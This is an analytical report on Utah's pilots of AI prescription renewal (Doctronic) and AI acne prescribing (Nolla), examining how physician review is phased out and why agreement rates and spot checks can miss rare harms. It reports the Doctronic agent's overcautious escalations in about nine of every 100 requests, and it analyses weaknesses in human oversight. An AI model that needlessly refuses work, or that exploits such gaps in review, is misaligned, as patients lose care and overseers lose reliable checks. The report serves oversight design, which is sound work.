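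False alarms are the main practical obstacle. Ghafouri calculates that if 1 percent of an agent's actions were faulty, only a quarter of the best model's warnings would concern a real fault. If 5 percent were faulty, 63 percent would. As the agent improves, a larger share of the warnings are false, and alert fatigue returns. If a hospital let the model block orders without asking anyone, it would mostly delay good ones. Passing the flagged orders to a person makes more sense, provided the person has the time and information to judge them.

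### When a reviewer can help

Reviewers need information that does not come from the system they are checking, as the UCSF overdose showed. When Ghafouri's models were given only the agent's final answer, they could not detect errors that did not change that answer, and a doctor with only that answer couldn't either. A doctor who approves renewals needs to see the test results and the current drug list directly.

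Forming a view before seeing the AI's also helps. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it first, especially when it came with a language model's explanation. Deciding first doesn't fully protect physicians, though. Those in the study of skin disease all committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, and they still gave up the right one in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong.

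Independent review takes time, and it has to happen before the plan becomes awkward to change. The physicians in Pakistan averaged twelve and a half minutes per case and were still misled, so time alone isn't enough, but ten seconds is barely enough to open the chart. Penda first planned to run its check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. In testing, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient by then and found it awkward to take back, so Penda moved the check to when the clinician finishes each part of the record.

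Errors also have to be common enough to keep the reviewer looking for them. The experiments can't show how well people catch rare ones, because the researchers made 30 to 50 percent of the advice wrong to get results from a few dozen doctors. A doctor who reviews a good agent's work would see errors far less often and, if Bainbridge is right, would catch a smaller share of them. A clinic could plant known errors in the approval queue, with a safeguard to stop them from reaching patients. That would give reviewers something to find and let the clinic measure how many they catch. Agreement rates, such as those from Utah's pilot, can't measure how many errors reviewers catch, because they rise when reviewers stop checking.

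Finally, reviewers need the authority to refuse, and refusing must not count against them. Penda's clinicians always had the final say, but Penda also ranked them by how many red alerts they left unresolved. The ranking was sensible when most alerts were right and clinicians were ignoring them, but it also discourages clinicians from rejecting the few alerts that are wrong. A clinic that ranked doctors by how quickly they cleared an agent's orders would similarly pressure them to approve.

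## Utah's pilot of prescription renewal by AI

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let an AI agent renew prescriptions for people living in the state. The agent belongs to Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. The contract is public under the title *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, but the parties signed it on 23 and 24 October.

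Utah normally requires a licence to authorise a renewal. Under the agreement, the state's licensing division will not act against Doctronic for letting software authorise renewals, as long as the company follows its own safety plan, which is part of the contract. The waiver lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once, by up to 12 more, or end it at any time. The service began in December 2025, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. Seven months after the state announced it, the service was still operating under prior approval.

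### How the agent handles a request

The patient first creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. According to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026), patients confirm that they are in Utah and share a selfie and a photo ID. The patient then photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label is hers. If it cannot read the label or match the name, it turns her away with an email address for technical support and does not pass her to a doctor.

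The software then queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of patients' prescriptions and the drugs pharmacies have supplied. If the query turns up a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

Next, a chatbot asks the patient what she takes the drug for, how she takes it, whether it works, and whether she has had side effects. It also asks about allergies, other drugs and supplements, recent changes in her health, and whether she has had the laboratory tests the drug requires. The software compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates. It should escalate if it finds conflicting information or signs of a complication, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point.

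An approved renewal covers 30, 60 or 90 days and goes to the patient's pharmacy with a label showing that it came from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to a Doctronic doctor. The agent may not change a dose or start a new drug. Doctronic co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fortune (2026) that the process almost always takes less than 30 minutes.

Suppose the patient with the blood-pressure tablet uses the service. If her doctor halved the dose last month and sent the pharmacy a new prescription, the Surescripts query should show the change. But if her doctor told her by phone to stop taking the tablets, the old prescription may still look active, and the agent will find out only if she mentions the call. The agent can also ask whether she has had her overdue kidney test, but it has no result to read, so the safety of the renewal depends largely on what she remembers and understands.

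### The three phases of review

The safety plan reduces the doctors' role in stages:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone to the pharmacy |
| 3 | All later patients | 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month |

Under the agreement, doctors' review in Phase 1 covers 250 patients across the whole system. Becker's Hospital Review, citing Politico, reported instead that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would have required 2,250 reviews because Doctronic's formulary has nine classes. The formulary lists 192 drugs, so 250 patients renewing one prescription each would average little more than one per drug. Common drugs would account for most of the requests, and doctors might finish Phase 1 without reviewing any renewals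 for some of the others.

Accounts of the later phases also conflict. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says that the company will sample 10 percent of cases in Phase 2. Under the agreement, doctors review all renewals in that phase, and sampling starts only in Phase 3. The state can amend the plan in writing, but when it wrote to its medical licensing board in April 2026, it described the same sequence as the agreement.

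In Phase 1, doctors approve renewals before they are issued, and in Phase 2, they review them afterward. Phase 3 would in effect fully automate the prescribing decision for the 90 to 95 percent of renewals that no doctor would look at, though a pharmacist would still dispense the drug. Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation. Ghafouri's experiments suggest that such a model could detect a wrong dose or a mismatched patient, but not a diagnosis that the patient never mentioned.

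The plan requires Doctronic to measure, among other things, how often doctors agree with the agent, but it sets no minimum rate of agreement for moving to the next phase. The state has said only that the company must first demonstrate consistent safety. Setting a minimum in advance would have made it harder to decide later that whatever rate the pilot achieved was good enough.

Seven months into the partnership, Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in Phase 1. Doctronic's *The Status Quo Is the Biggest Risk* likewise says that its physicians review every renewal. This is easy to miss because Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Refill Formulary* advertises an AI with authority to renew prescriptions "without a physician in the loop". The agreement eventually permits that, but it was not yet happening.

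Either the pilot had handled fewer than 250 patients by then, or the state had kept prior approval in place longer than the plan required. The founders had told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the service in its first year.

#### The doctor named on the prescription

The agreement also provides for a "named prescriber", a clinician employed or contracted by Doctronic who is formally listed as the prescriber for the renewal. The licensing division will not discipline these clinicians for relying on the AI, but only if they act solely as the named prescriber and do not deal directly with the patient or another health professional.

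In Phase 1, a doctor has reviewed the renewal, but in Phase 3 a pharmacist could receive one in the name of a doctor who has never seen it. Read literally, the provision also gives named prescribers a reason not to phone a patient whose renewal worries them, because they would lose its protection by calling. The state may have wanted the normal rules to apply once a doctor becomes involved in someone's care, which is reasonable, but it could have exempted calls made to check a renewal.

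### Access, adherence and the 99.2 percent figure

Doctronic's proposal aims to make prescriptions easier to renew. All but five of Utah's counties have too few primary care doctors in at least part of the county. Patients often discover at the pharmacy that their prescription has expired, and the pharmacist then has to get a new one from the doctor. The proposal cites estimates that Americans' failure to take medicines as prescribed costs $100 billion to $300 billion a year in direct health care spending. In the Utah Department of Commerce's launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz said that easier renewals would improve adherence and reduce unnecessary emergency visits.

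Faster renewals can address only part of this problem. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that friction in getting a prescription accounts for about 30 percent of it, but his examples of friction include being unable to afford the drug. Becker's Hospital Review reports that a renewal costs $4, but a quick renewal does not make an expensive drug cheaper. It also does little for people who forget their tablets or stop taking them because of side effects. The patients most likely to use the service are those already trying to get their medicine.

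About three months after launch, the state had no robust evidence of benefit. It had anecdotes about round-the-clock service, support in several languages and convenience for some pharmacists. The state had scheduled most measures of benefit for the later phases, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

Doctronic's main evidence before the launch was a comparison of its AI with board-certified clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. The company reported that the treatment plans aligned in 99.2 percent of the visits. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) reports that these data impressed the Utah Department of Commerce. A department spokesperson then told Axios that the AI's prescription recommendations had matched those of doctors in more than 99 percent of cases. A reader could easily think this figure referred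 to renewals.

The study used urgent-care visits to test whether the AI could diagnose people who had just fallen ill. It did not test renewals. To renew a prescription safely, the AI has to notice when a long-standing treatment no longer suits a patient, even one who feels well.

Even for urgent care, the figure needs some caution. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 405 of 500 visits (81 percent), while the treatment plans aligned in 496. So in at least 91 visits, the plans aligned even though the diagnoses differed. This is plausible for minor illnesses, since doctors often recommend rest and fluids for several infections, but the researchers may also have counted loosely similar plans as aligned. Doctronic's two founders co-wrote the study.

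Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, made a similar criticism in a commentary for JAMA Health Forum. As summarised in *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), she considered the pre-launch evidence limited. She also objected that nobody planned to evaluate the pilot independently or publish Doctronic's own findings. The state published results two months later and has since started a third-party evaluation. It also lists Mello as a member of its advisory group on AI in health care.

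Oskowitz told Politico that the AI is "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review. That claim goes much further than his company's evidence.

### The first five months of results

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the agent recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. The agent escalated the other 28 percent, and physicians judged 69 percent of these escalations appropriate. Converted to counts for every 100 requests, the results look like this:

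| Agent's decision | Reviewing physician's view | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 66 |
| Renew | Wanted more information | 6 |
| Escalate | Agreed | 19 |
| Escalate | Thought it overcautious | 9 |

The physician agreed with the agent's decision in about 85 of every 100 requests. In the six disputed renewals, the physician wanted something the agent had not obtained, such as a confirmatory lab result. The nine overcautious escalations took up patients' time. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), patients whose cases the agent escalated were offered a telehealth appointment with a person.

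The agent seems able to tell easy requests from difficult ones. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals it recommended. If it had recommended every renewal, they would have agreed about three quarters of the time, assuming they accepted the ones they thought it was wrong to escalate.

#### The 97 percent figure

Marginal Revolution, an economics blog, gave a different agreement rate, 97 percent. According to Fierce Healthcare, a second physician reviewed a recommended renewal when the first asked for more information. In 97 percent of recommended renewals, at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. That is about 70 of the 72 renewals the agent recommended per 100 requests. In the six disputed cases, the second physician sided with the agent in about four and with the first physician in the other two.

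This procedure could only raise the agreement rate, because the second physicians reviewed only the disputed renewals and not the 66 that the first physicians had accepted. If they had reviewed those too and objected to 9 percent, another six renewals would have been in dispute. The 91 percent figure is the better measure of how often a single doctor accepts the agent's recommendation.

A second physician upheld roughly one in three of the objections, a much higher rate than the one in eleven recommendations that physicians objected to overall. Unless the second physicians were deferring to their colleagues, at least some of the disputed renewals probably had a real gap in the information.

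In *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the licensing board, officials say that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. The published percentages cannot confirm this, because they compare two physicians only in cases where one had already objected. To measure how often physicians ordinarily disagree, the state would need two of them to review the same random sample of requests independently.

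#### What the reviewing physicians could not see

Fierce Healthcare, TechTarget and Marginal Revolution all report percentages without giving the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because one serious error in 50 renewals would mean something very different from one in 5,000.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and they judged each renewal from information the agent had gathered. If the agent failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a new diagnosis, the physician could agree with a dangerous renewal and the case would count as a success. As in the UCSF overdose, the reviewer relied on much the same information as the original decision. The agent's recommendation may also have influenced the physicians if they saw it before deciding.

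A better test would give outside doctors each patient's full medical record and hide the agent's recommendation from them. The state has begun a third-party evaluation and says it will validate the reported data. Checking that Doctronic counted its physicians' decisions correctly would be worthwhile but would not show what those physicians had missed.

The safety record is limited in a similar way, because a licensed clinician had to authorise every renewal and the record therefore reflects the agent and the clinician together. About three months in, nobody had reported a serious incident to the state, and Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and its clinicians as posing anywhere from no risk to minor-to-moderate risk. An outside security test found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, though the state concluded that the pilot's safeguards substantially limit the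 likelihood of harm to typical users.

Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. This would help patients if the agent can learn to distinguish the nine overcautious escalations in every 100 requests from the 19 that physicians wanted escalated. Otherwise, it will approve more renewals that it should not. The five-month results would also come from an earlier version of the system. According to TechTarget, Mello warns that once an organisation has accepted an AI tool, the vendor may change it substantially without facing the same scrutiny again.

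### The licensing board asks for a suspension

The medical licensing board advises the state on regulating doctors. On 20 April 2026, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the service was live. It argued that a clinician must reassess the patient at every renewal, adjust the dose if necessary, and check for side effects and interactions. Otherwise, it warned, patients could stay on outdated or inferior treatment for months or years.

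The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that a licensed physician was approving every renewal. It invited the board to examine the data and help assess future proposals. It also noted that the board was supposed to make such recommendations in public meetings.

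The state's reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, because stopping the pilot in April would have ended a service in which a doctor still had the final say. It is much weaker on the board's underlying objection, which is about what happens when doctors stop approving each renewal. Fierce Healthcare reports that the two sides have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians, a professional body for internal medicine doctors, also opposes letting AI approve renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. In a letter to the board's chair, it argues that a request for more tablets can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. Mello's commentary makes the related point that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in and check on the rest of their health.

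The agreement partly addresses this by limiting how many times a patient can renew a drug before seeing a clinician. But the limit depends on the accepted standard of care for each drug, and a telehealth visit counts as seeing one. A doctor on a video call can ask about chest pain but cannot feel a lump or take the patient's blood pressure. However, refusing renewals is a harsh way to get patients to attend a check-up, and those who cannot get an appointment may stop taking the drug.

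### How Doctronic compares with ordinary renewals

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave the state's fullest defence of the pilot on 6 May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The office considered whether Doctronic should have to obtain a patient's electronic health record before renewing a drug.

It accepted that the record would help. A full record may contain blood-test results, blood-pressure readings, allergies and letters from specialists. It might show that a doctor had stopped a drug that still looked active in the pharmacy data, or that a patient taking an antidepressant had since been diagnosed with bipolar disorder. A Surescripts query does not reliably provide any of this.

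But the office argued that ordinary renewals often happen without this information too. In many clinics, a covering doctor works through a queue of requests with only a limited look at recent tests. Telehealth companies renew drugs for patients their clinicians have never met. Most states let pharmacists supply an emergency refill when they cannot reach the prescriber, and in Utah a pharmacist can do this from the pharmacy's own records. Requiring the full record would hold Doctronic to a higher standard than several services the law already allows.

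This is a strong reply to the board, whose description of renewals sounds more like what doctors should do than what they always do. Robert Wachter, who documented the UCSF overdose, seems to agree. According to Doctronic, he has said that making patients phone and wait for a statin, a common cholesterol drug, wastes doctors' time, and that he would let AI renew his own.

The argument has limits, several of which the office acknowledges. The office had no precise national data on how closely doctors examine each renewal. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. The pilot covers long-term illness, where past records matter most. Even a busy clinic that renews a prescription carelessly might have the patient's test results on file and see her again. The argument also lacks a direct comparison of error rates between Doctronic and ordinary clinics for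 similar patients.

The office also weighed the harm from missed medication, citing an estimate that it contributes to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. But the estimate covers every reason for not taking a drug, and the pilot has not yet been shown to prevent any of these deaths.

#### Encouraging patients to share their records

The office considered requiring Doctronic to retrieve the record or have the patient attend a free telehealth appointment. It decided instead that Doctronic should recommend these steps on the first or second visit, let patients refuse, and record their reasons. It worried that a strict rule would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1 percent of Utah's adults by one estimate.

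That concern seems overstated, because the strict rule would have excluded only patients who neither retrieved a record nor took the free appointment. The rule would have had a different weakness, since a video appointment produces a blood-test result only if the doctor orders a test and the patient has it done.

The office gave two reasons for thinking that a strict rule would add little safety. First, physicians were already reviewing every renewal. But that protection ends with Phase 1, and the physicians may be missing the same test results that the agent is missing. Second, the office said the formulary already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum gives statins and the diabetes drug metformin as examples of drugs for which blood tests are relevant, and the signed formulary includes both.

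### The formulary and the new conditions

The formulary attached to the agreement lists 192 drugs. Many are fairly harmless, such as vitamin D, antihistamines and laxatives. Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* reports Mello's view that most of the drugs are low risk. But the list also includes treatments for heart failure, diabetes and depression, as well as anticoagulants, which can cause serious bleeding.

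The agreement excludes controlled substances. Doctronic also leaves out ADHD drugs and injectables, including insulin, and the office adds short-course antibiotics to the exclusions. Becker's Hospital Review says that the pilot also excludes pain management drugs, but the signed list includes the painkillers ibuprofen, naproxen and celecoxib.

Members of Utah's pharmacy and medical boards had criticised the inclusion of several riskier drugs. After consulting clinical experts, the office proposed new conditions for them in the May memorandum:

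| Drug | Proposed condition |
|---|---|
| Flecainide, for irregular heartbeat | Remove it from the formulary |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures before every renewal, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first supply to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician review twice a year after that |
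| Prednisone and similar steroids | Never renew short courses automatically. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, for high blood pressure | Require a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill and a physician visit at day 90 |

These conditions are more useful than a general encouragement to share records. A missing blood test is now a reason to withhold the drug, so safety no longer depends on the patient remembering whether they had one. The required tests and visits, together with the 30-day first supply, also provide a little of the feedback that insulin pumps have, though over weeks instead of minutes.

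The conditions do not cover every similar drug. The office did not name ticagrelor, which also prevents clots and is on the signed list. Chlorthalidone is a diuretic, and the list contains several others, including furosemide and spironolactone. The office proposed no blood-test requirement for these and gave no reason for treating them differently. The new conditions would catch the overdue test of the patient with the blood-pressure tablet if she takes chlorthalidone, because they require a basic metabolic panel, which includes a measure of kidney function. They would not catch it if she takes lisinopril, which is also on the list and also calls for kidney tests.

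Published counts of the formulary range from 190 to 192 drugs, which has made it hard to tell how many the state removed. Clinical experts had several drugs removed before the launch. The state's slides for the licensing board list only one removal since then. They do not name the drug, but it was almost certainly flecainide, the only one the memorandum proposed removing by name. The slides also list other changes to the pilot, including clearer procedures for certain drugs and improved health-record requirements, but give no details.

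### Liability for a wrong renewal

The agreement protects Doctronic and its named prescribers from action by the licensing division, but injured patients keep their right to sue. Doctronic told Politico that it had malpractice insurance holding its AI to the same standard as a physician. But according to the May memorandum, its terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. At $4 a renewal, the cap would be $200 for any patient with 50 or fewer renewals in six months.

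The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for claims about renewals. It also wanted Doctronic to stop denying that a doctor–patient relationship exists in the renewal service, since doctors are normally liable for the kind of judgement involved in issuing a prescription. According to the state's slides, the terms have since been updated to clarify liability, but the slides do not include the new wording.

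Even with better terms, a patient might struggle to win a case. Mello told Stanford Law School that courts have not worked out how liability applies to this kind of AI, mainly because few people have brought claims. The patient would have to show that the renewal was negligent, and Doctronic could reply that she had answered a question incorrectly. The agreement requires the company to log every decision point, so it should at least be possible to check what the agent asked and what she told it.

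## Utah's first AI-written prescriptions and the staged removal of review

On 5 October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which software writes prescriptions for acne. Nolla's app assesses the patient's skin and picks the drug, whereas Doctronic's agent can only renew a drug that a clinician has already chosen. According to HealthDay (2026), Utah is the first state to let an AI program prescribe without a doctor writing the prescription. For now, doctors approve each prescription before it goes out. The state plans to remove that approval in stages, with numerical conditions that Doctronic's plan lacked. These conditions make it possible to work out how much can be learned from each stage.

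### From a face scan to a prescription

Patients must be at least 18 and pay $4.99 a month for the app. They fill in a medical questionnaire and photograph their face from five angles. The questionnaire takes 10 to 15 minutes, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State*. The software rates how oily the skin is and scores the acne on a scale from clear to severe. It then uses the score and the patient's medical history to pick a treatment, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy.

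The formulary has only eight drugs, all applied to the skin, including certain retinoids (relatives of vitamin A) and antibacterial treatments. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports Nolla's claim that the app can select only from treatment pathways approved in advance. If that is right, the app should not be able to multiply a dose by mistake, as the ordering system at UCSF did.

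The agreement excludes severe acne and all oral drugs, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug often known as Accutane. It also excludes pregnant patients and people with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. If the software's confidence is too low to recommend a treatment, it refers the patient to a doctor, according to KDXU's *Utah First to Launch Acne A.I. Prescriptions*. Patients check in weekly through the app, and those who are not improving move to one of Nolla's clinicians.

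### Why a first prescription differs from a renewal

When a patient renews a drug, a clinician has already made the diagnosis and chosen the treatment, and the patient has usually taken it for months. The agent has to check for important changes. With a first prescription, the agent has to get the diagnosis right, and nobody knows how the patient will react to the drug. Rosacea, another skin condition, can look like acne in a photograph. A dermatologist examining the patient's face might also notice a suspicious mole unrelated to the spots.

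Nolla has some experience with that last problem, because its first product, launched in Norway in November 2024, screened for skin cancer, according to Beauty Independent's *Fresh Off $4.5M Raise, This AI Startup Offers Acne Care*. But a patient who opens an acne app has not asked for a cancer check and may wrongly assume she has had one.

First prescriptions are therefore harder to automate than renewals of the same drug, so Utah has started with much milder drugs. Zach Boyd, who directs Utah's AI office, calls acne "comparatively low risk" in KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and some of the drugs are already available over the counter. A patient whose skin burns can stop using the cream immediately, and the skin will usually recover.

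Acne is also easier for patients to monitor than many conditions treated with tablets, because a patient can see her skin getting worse but cannot feel her kidneys slowly failing. The weekly check-ins are far less frequent than an insulin pump's five-minute cycle, but they are much better than the 90 days without contact that can follow a renewal.

The state announced a second prescribing pilot on the same day, in which the company August AI will renew existing prescriptions for stable adults with long-term illnesses. Its first formulary has about 148 drugs, starting with the lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. The software may not start a drug, substitute another or change a dose. It checks each request against Surescripts and screens for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidal thoughts. August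 AI makes a narrower decision than Nolla, but about a much wider range of drugs, many of which could do more harm than an acne cream. The state says the agreement improves on earlier ones because it has a formulary sorted by risk, better links to health records and outside evaluation. Doctors will review renewals in advance at first, and August AI needs written approval to reduce that review. The pilot had not begun by 8 October.

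### The three stages and the conditions for advancing

HealthDay, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, gives these stages for Nolla's pilot:

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Every prescription, before it goes out |
| 2 | Next 400 | Every prescription, in a weekly review after it has gone out |
| 3 | All later patients | At least 10 percent of prescriptions, once a month |

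Other accounts differ. ASCO AI in Oncology puts 500 patients in the second stage and says doctors will review their prescriptions daily, then check a weekly sample in the third stage. NDTV Profit counts prescriptions instead of patients, so the early stages would end sooner if some patients receive more than one.

Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), a law firm's summary of the agreements, lists two conditions for moving to the next stage. The app's prescriptions must match the reviewing physicians' decisions at least 95 percent of the time, and the app must catch every "hard stop", a case where the patient does not qualify for the drug and a physician must take over immediately. Nolla also needs the state's approval to advance.

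Physicians accepted 91 percent of the renewals by Doctronic's agent in its first five months. That rate would have fallen short of 95 percent, although the two companies may count agreement differently.

Holland & Knight also reports that two physicians will review every prescription in the first stage. If they decide separately, the state will learn how often doctors agree with each other about acne treatment, which Doctronic's published results could not show. That would help the state interpret the app's score. For example, a score of 95 percent would look better if the two physicians agreed on only 92 percent of patients than if they agreed on 99 percent.

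The state has also tried to avoid another dispute with the medical licensing board. Nolla met with the board before the state approved the pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

#### Evidence before and since the launch

Nolla says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of the app's recommendations in real cases. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases before the launch. If the 96 percent comes from those cases, clinicians may have disagreed with nearly 400 recommendations. Knowing what they disagreed about would be much more useful than a more precise percentage, because a disagreement could be a trivial preference for a different gel or a serious objection to giving a pregnant patient a retinoid.

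Utah appears to let applicants choose what kind of proof to submit. *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, asks for "any evidence the product will work as intended" and suggests academic literature, earlier testing or FDA clearance. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review. If it is, Utah cannot waive that review, because the state can waive only its own rules.

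Nolla must send the state monthly reports on how many patients it has served and what happened to them, and report adverse events within 24 hours. As of late November 2026, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Commerce News & Announcements* listed the launch but no results.

### What 100 or 500 patients can show

Suppose the first 100 patients use the app and none of them has a serious reaction. The true rate of serious reactions could still be as high as about 3 percent, because at that rate a group of 100 would escape unharmed about one time in 20 (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). Statisticians call this the 95 percent upper bound. With no events, it is roughly three divided by the number of patients:

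| Patients with no serious event | 95% upper bound on the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even if 500 patients had no serious events, the true rate could still be six in every 1,000. It could also be far lower, or even zero, but the trial would be too small to tell.

The first 100 patients also provide weaker evidence about the app than the table suggests because doctors approve every prescription first, as in Doctronic's pilot. Only the 400 patients in the second stage show what happens when the app acts first. If none of them had a serious reaction, the upper bound would be about 0.75 percent.

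Acne creams usually take several weeks to work. If 100 people sign up in the first fortnight and doctors review their prescriptions promptly, the
state could move to the next stage before anyone knows how most of those patients fared.

The condition about hard stops allows no misses, but only ineligible patients can test it. If ten of the first 100 patients are ineligible and the app stops all ten, it could still be missing as many as 26 percent of such patients. Nolla could test this better, without risk to anyone, by running 300 past or invented cases of ineligible patients through the app. If the app stopped all 300, the upper bound on its miss rate would fall to 1 percent for cases of that kind. The test would still not show how often real patients give wrong answers about a pregnancy or another illness.

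If doctors agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89 to 98 percent. An app with a true rate of 90 percent would reach 95 out of 100 about one time in 17, and an app with a true rate of 96 percent, close to what Nolla claims, would fall short about one time in five. The threshold can therefore screen out a poor system, but it cannot reliably distinguish a good one from a slightly worse one.

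### How rare harms escape a high agreement rate

A larger sample would narrow these ranges but wouldn't fix the main weakness of agreement as a measure, which is that it counts all disagreements equally. If one standard gel suited 95 of every 100 eligible patients, a program that ignored the photographs and prescribed that gel to everyone would reach the 95 percent threshold. It would be wrong for the other five, and one of them might be the only patient at risk of real harm.

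As with Doctronic's renewals, doctors and the app can agree on a mistake because they rely on the same information, such as a questionnaire in which a patient left out her pregnancy.

In the third stage, most prescriptions would get no review. If the app issued 1,000 prescriptions a month, one in 1,000 were seriously harmful, and doctors checked 100 at random, the chance that a month's sample included a harmful prescription would be about 10 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). If doctors recognised only half of the harmful prescriptions they saw, the chance of finding one would fall to about 5 percent.

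Over a year, the app would issue about 12 harmful prescriptions. Doctors would have about a 70 percent chance of sampling at least one of them, and about a 45 percent chance of both sampling one and recognising it as harmful. The year's spot checks would therefore be quite likely to find nothing wrong while a dozen patients were harmed. If the app had a tenth as many users, a 10 percent sample would be ten prescriptions a month and would very rarely include a harmful one.

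Random checks are much better at finding common faults than rare ones. If an update caused the app to choose the wrong drug for one patient in 20, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include some of the errors. But with monthly reviews, the fault could affect patients for weeks before a doctor checked the prescriptions.

### Better ways to look for harm

Doctors could find more of the rare errors by choosing which prescriptions to check. They might review every retinoid prescribed to a woman who could become pregnant, every case near the border with severe acne and every patient whose skin got worse. If the riskiest 100 prescriptions each month included half of the harmful ones, checking those 100 would give any harmful prescription a 50 percent chance of being reviewed, compared with 10 percent for a random sample of the same size. The state should still require some random checks, because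 targeted checks can miss risks that nobody has thought of. NDTV Profit reports that the monthly reviews will also include cases escalated because of uncertainty, which should help but will not catch errors in cases the app fails to flag as uncertain.

Following up every patient would help even more, because it could reveal bad outcomes, such as a rash, even when every doctor would have approved the prescription. Nolla already has weekly check-ins, so the extra cost would be small. But patients who have a bad reaction may cancel their subscription, and Nolla would have to contact them by phone or email to learn what happened. Leaving them out of a follow-up report would make the app look safer than it is.

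Utah's new network of outside evaluators could supply information the app does not have. For example, dermatologists could examine a few hundred patients in person, without knowing what the app had prescribed, and measure how often the app mistook another condition for acne.

The state also needs rules for bringing prior approval back. Holland & Knight describes what Nolla must achieve to reduce review, but not what would restore it. A serious reaction or a missed hard stop in the third stage could return the app to prior approval until Nolla had found the cause. A substantial change to the software should do the same, since the first 500 patients tested the old version. Repeating the first stage would take two physicians less than three and a half hours each, if each reviewed 100 prescriptions at two minutes per prescription.

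### Whether mild side effects justify a small trial

Ruling out a serious-harm rate above one in 1,000 would require about 3,000 patients with no serious events. Nolla's defenders could reasonably reply that this is excessive for a cream. If the worst likely outcome is peeling skin, even a 3 percent rate would be tolerable, and 100 patients are enough to detect anything much more common. A 3 percent rate of serious bleeding from an anticoagulant would be unacceptable.

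Caution can also harm patients. Nolla says that Utahns wait 61 days on average to see a dermatologist and that 11 counties have none. HealthDay reports that a visit typically costs $150 to $300, while the app costs about $5 a month and a custom-mixed medicine about $50. Acne can leave permanent scars, so some patients who wait for treatment suffer irreversible harm. These figures make it plausible that the app reaches people who would otherwise go without care, but they don't show that it does.

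John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, disagrees with letting AI practise medicine on its own. He says it would have to meet the same very high standards as people, and he doubts that it can. His objection seems too broad for this formulary. Patients already buy some of these drugs without seeing anyone, so the app may not be replacing any medical judgement.

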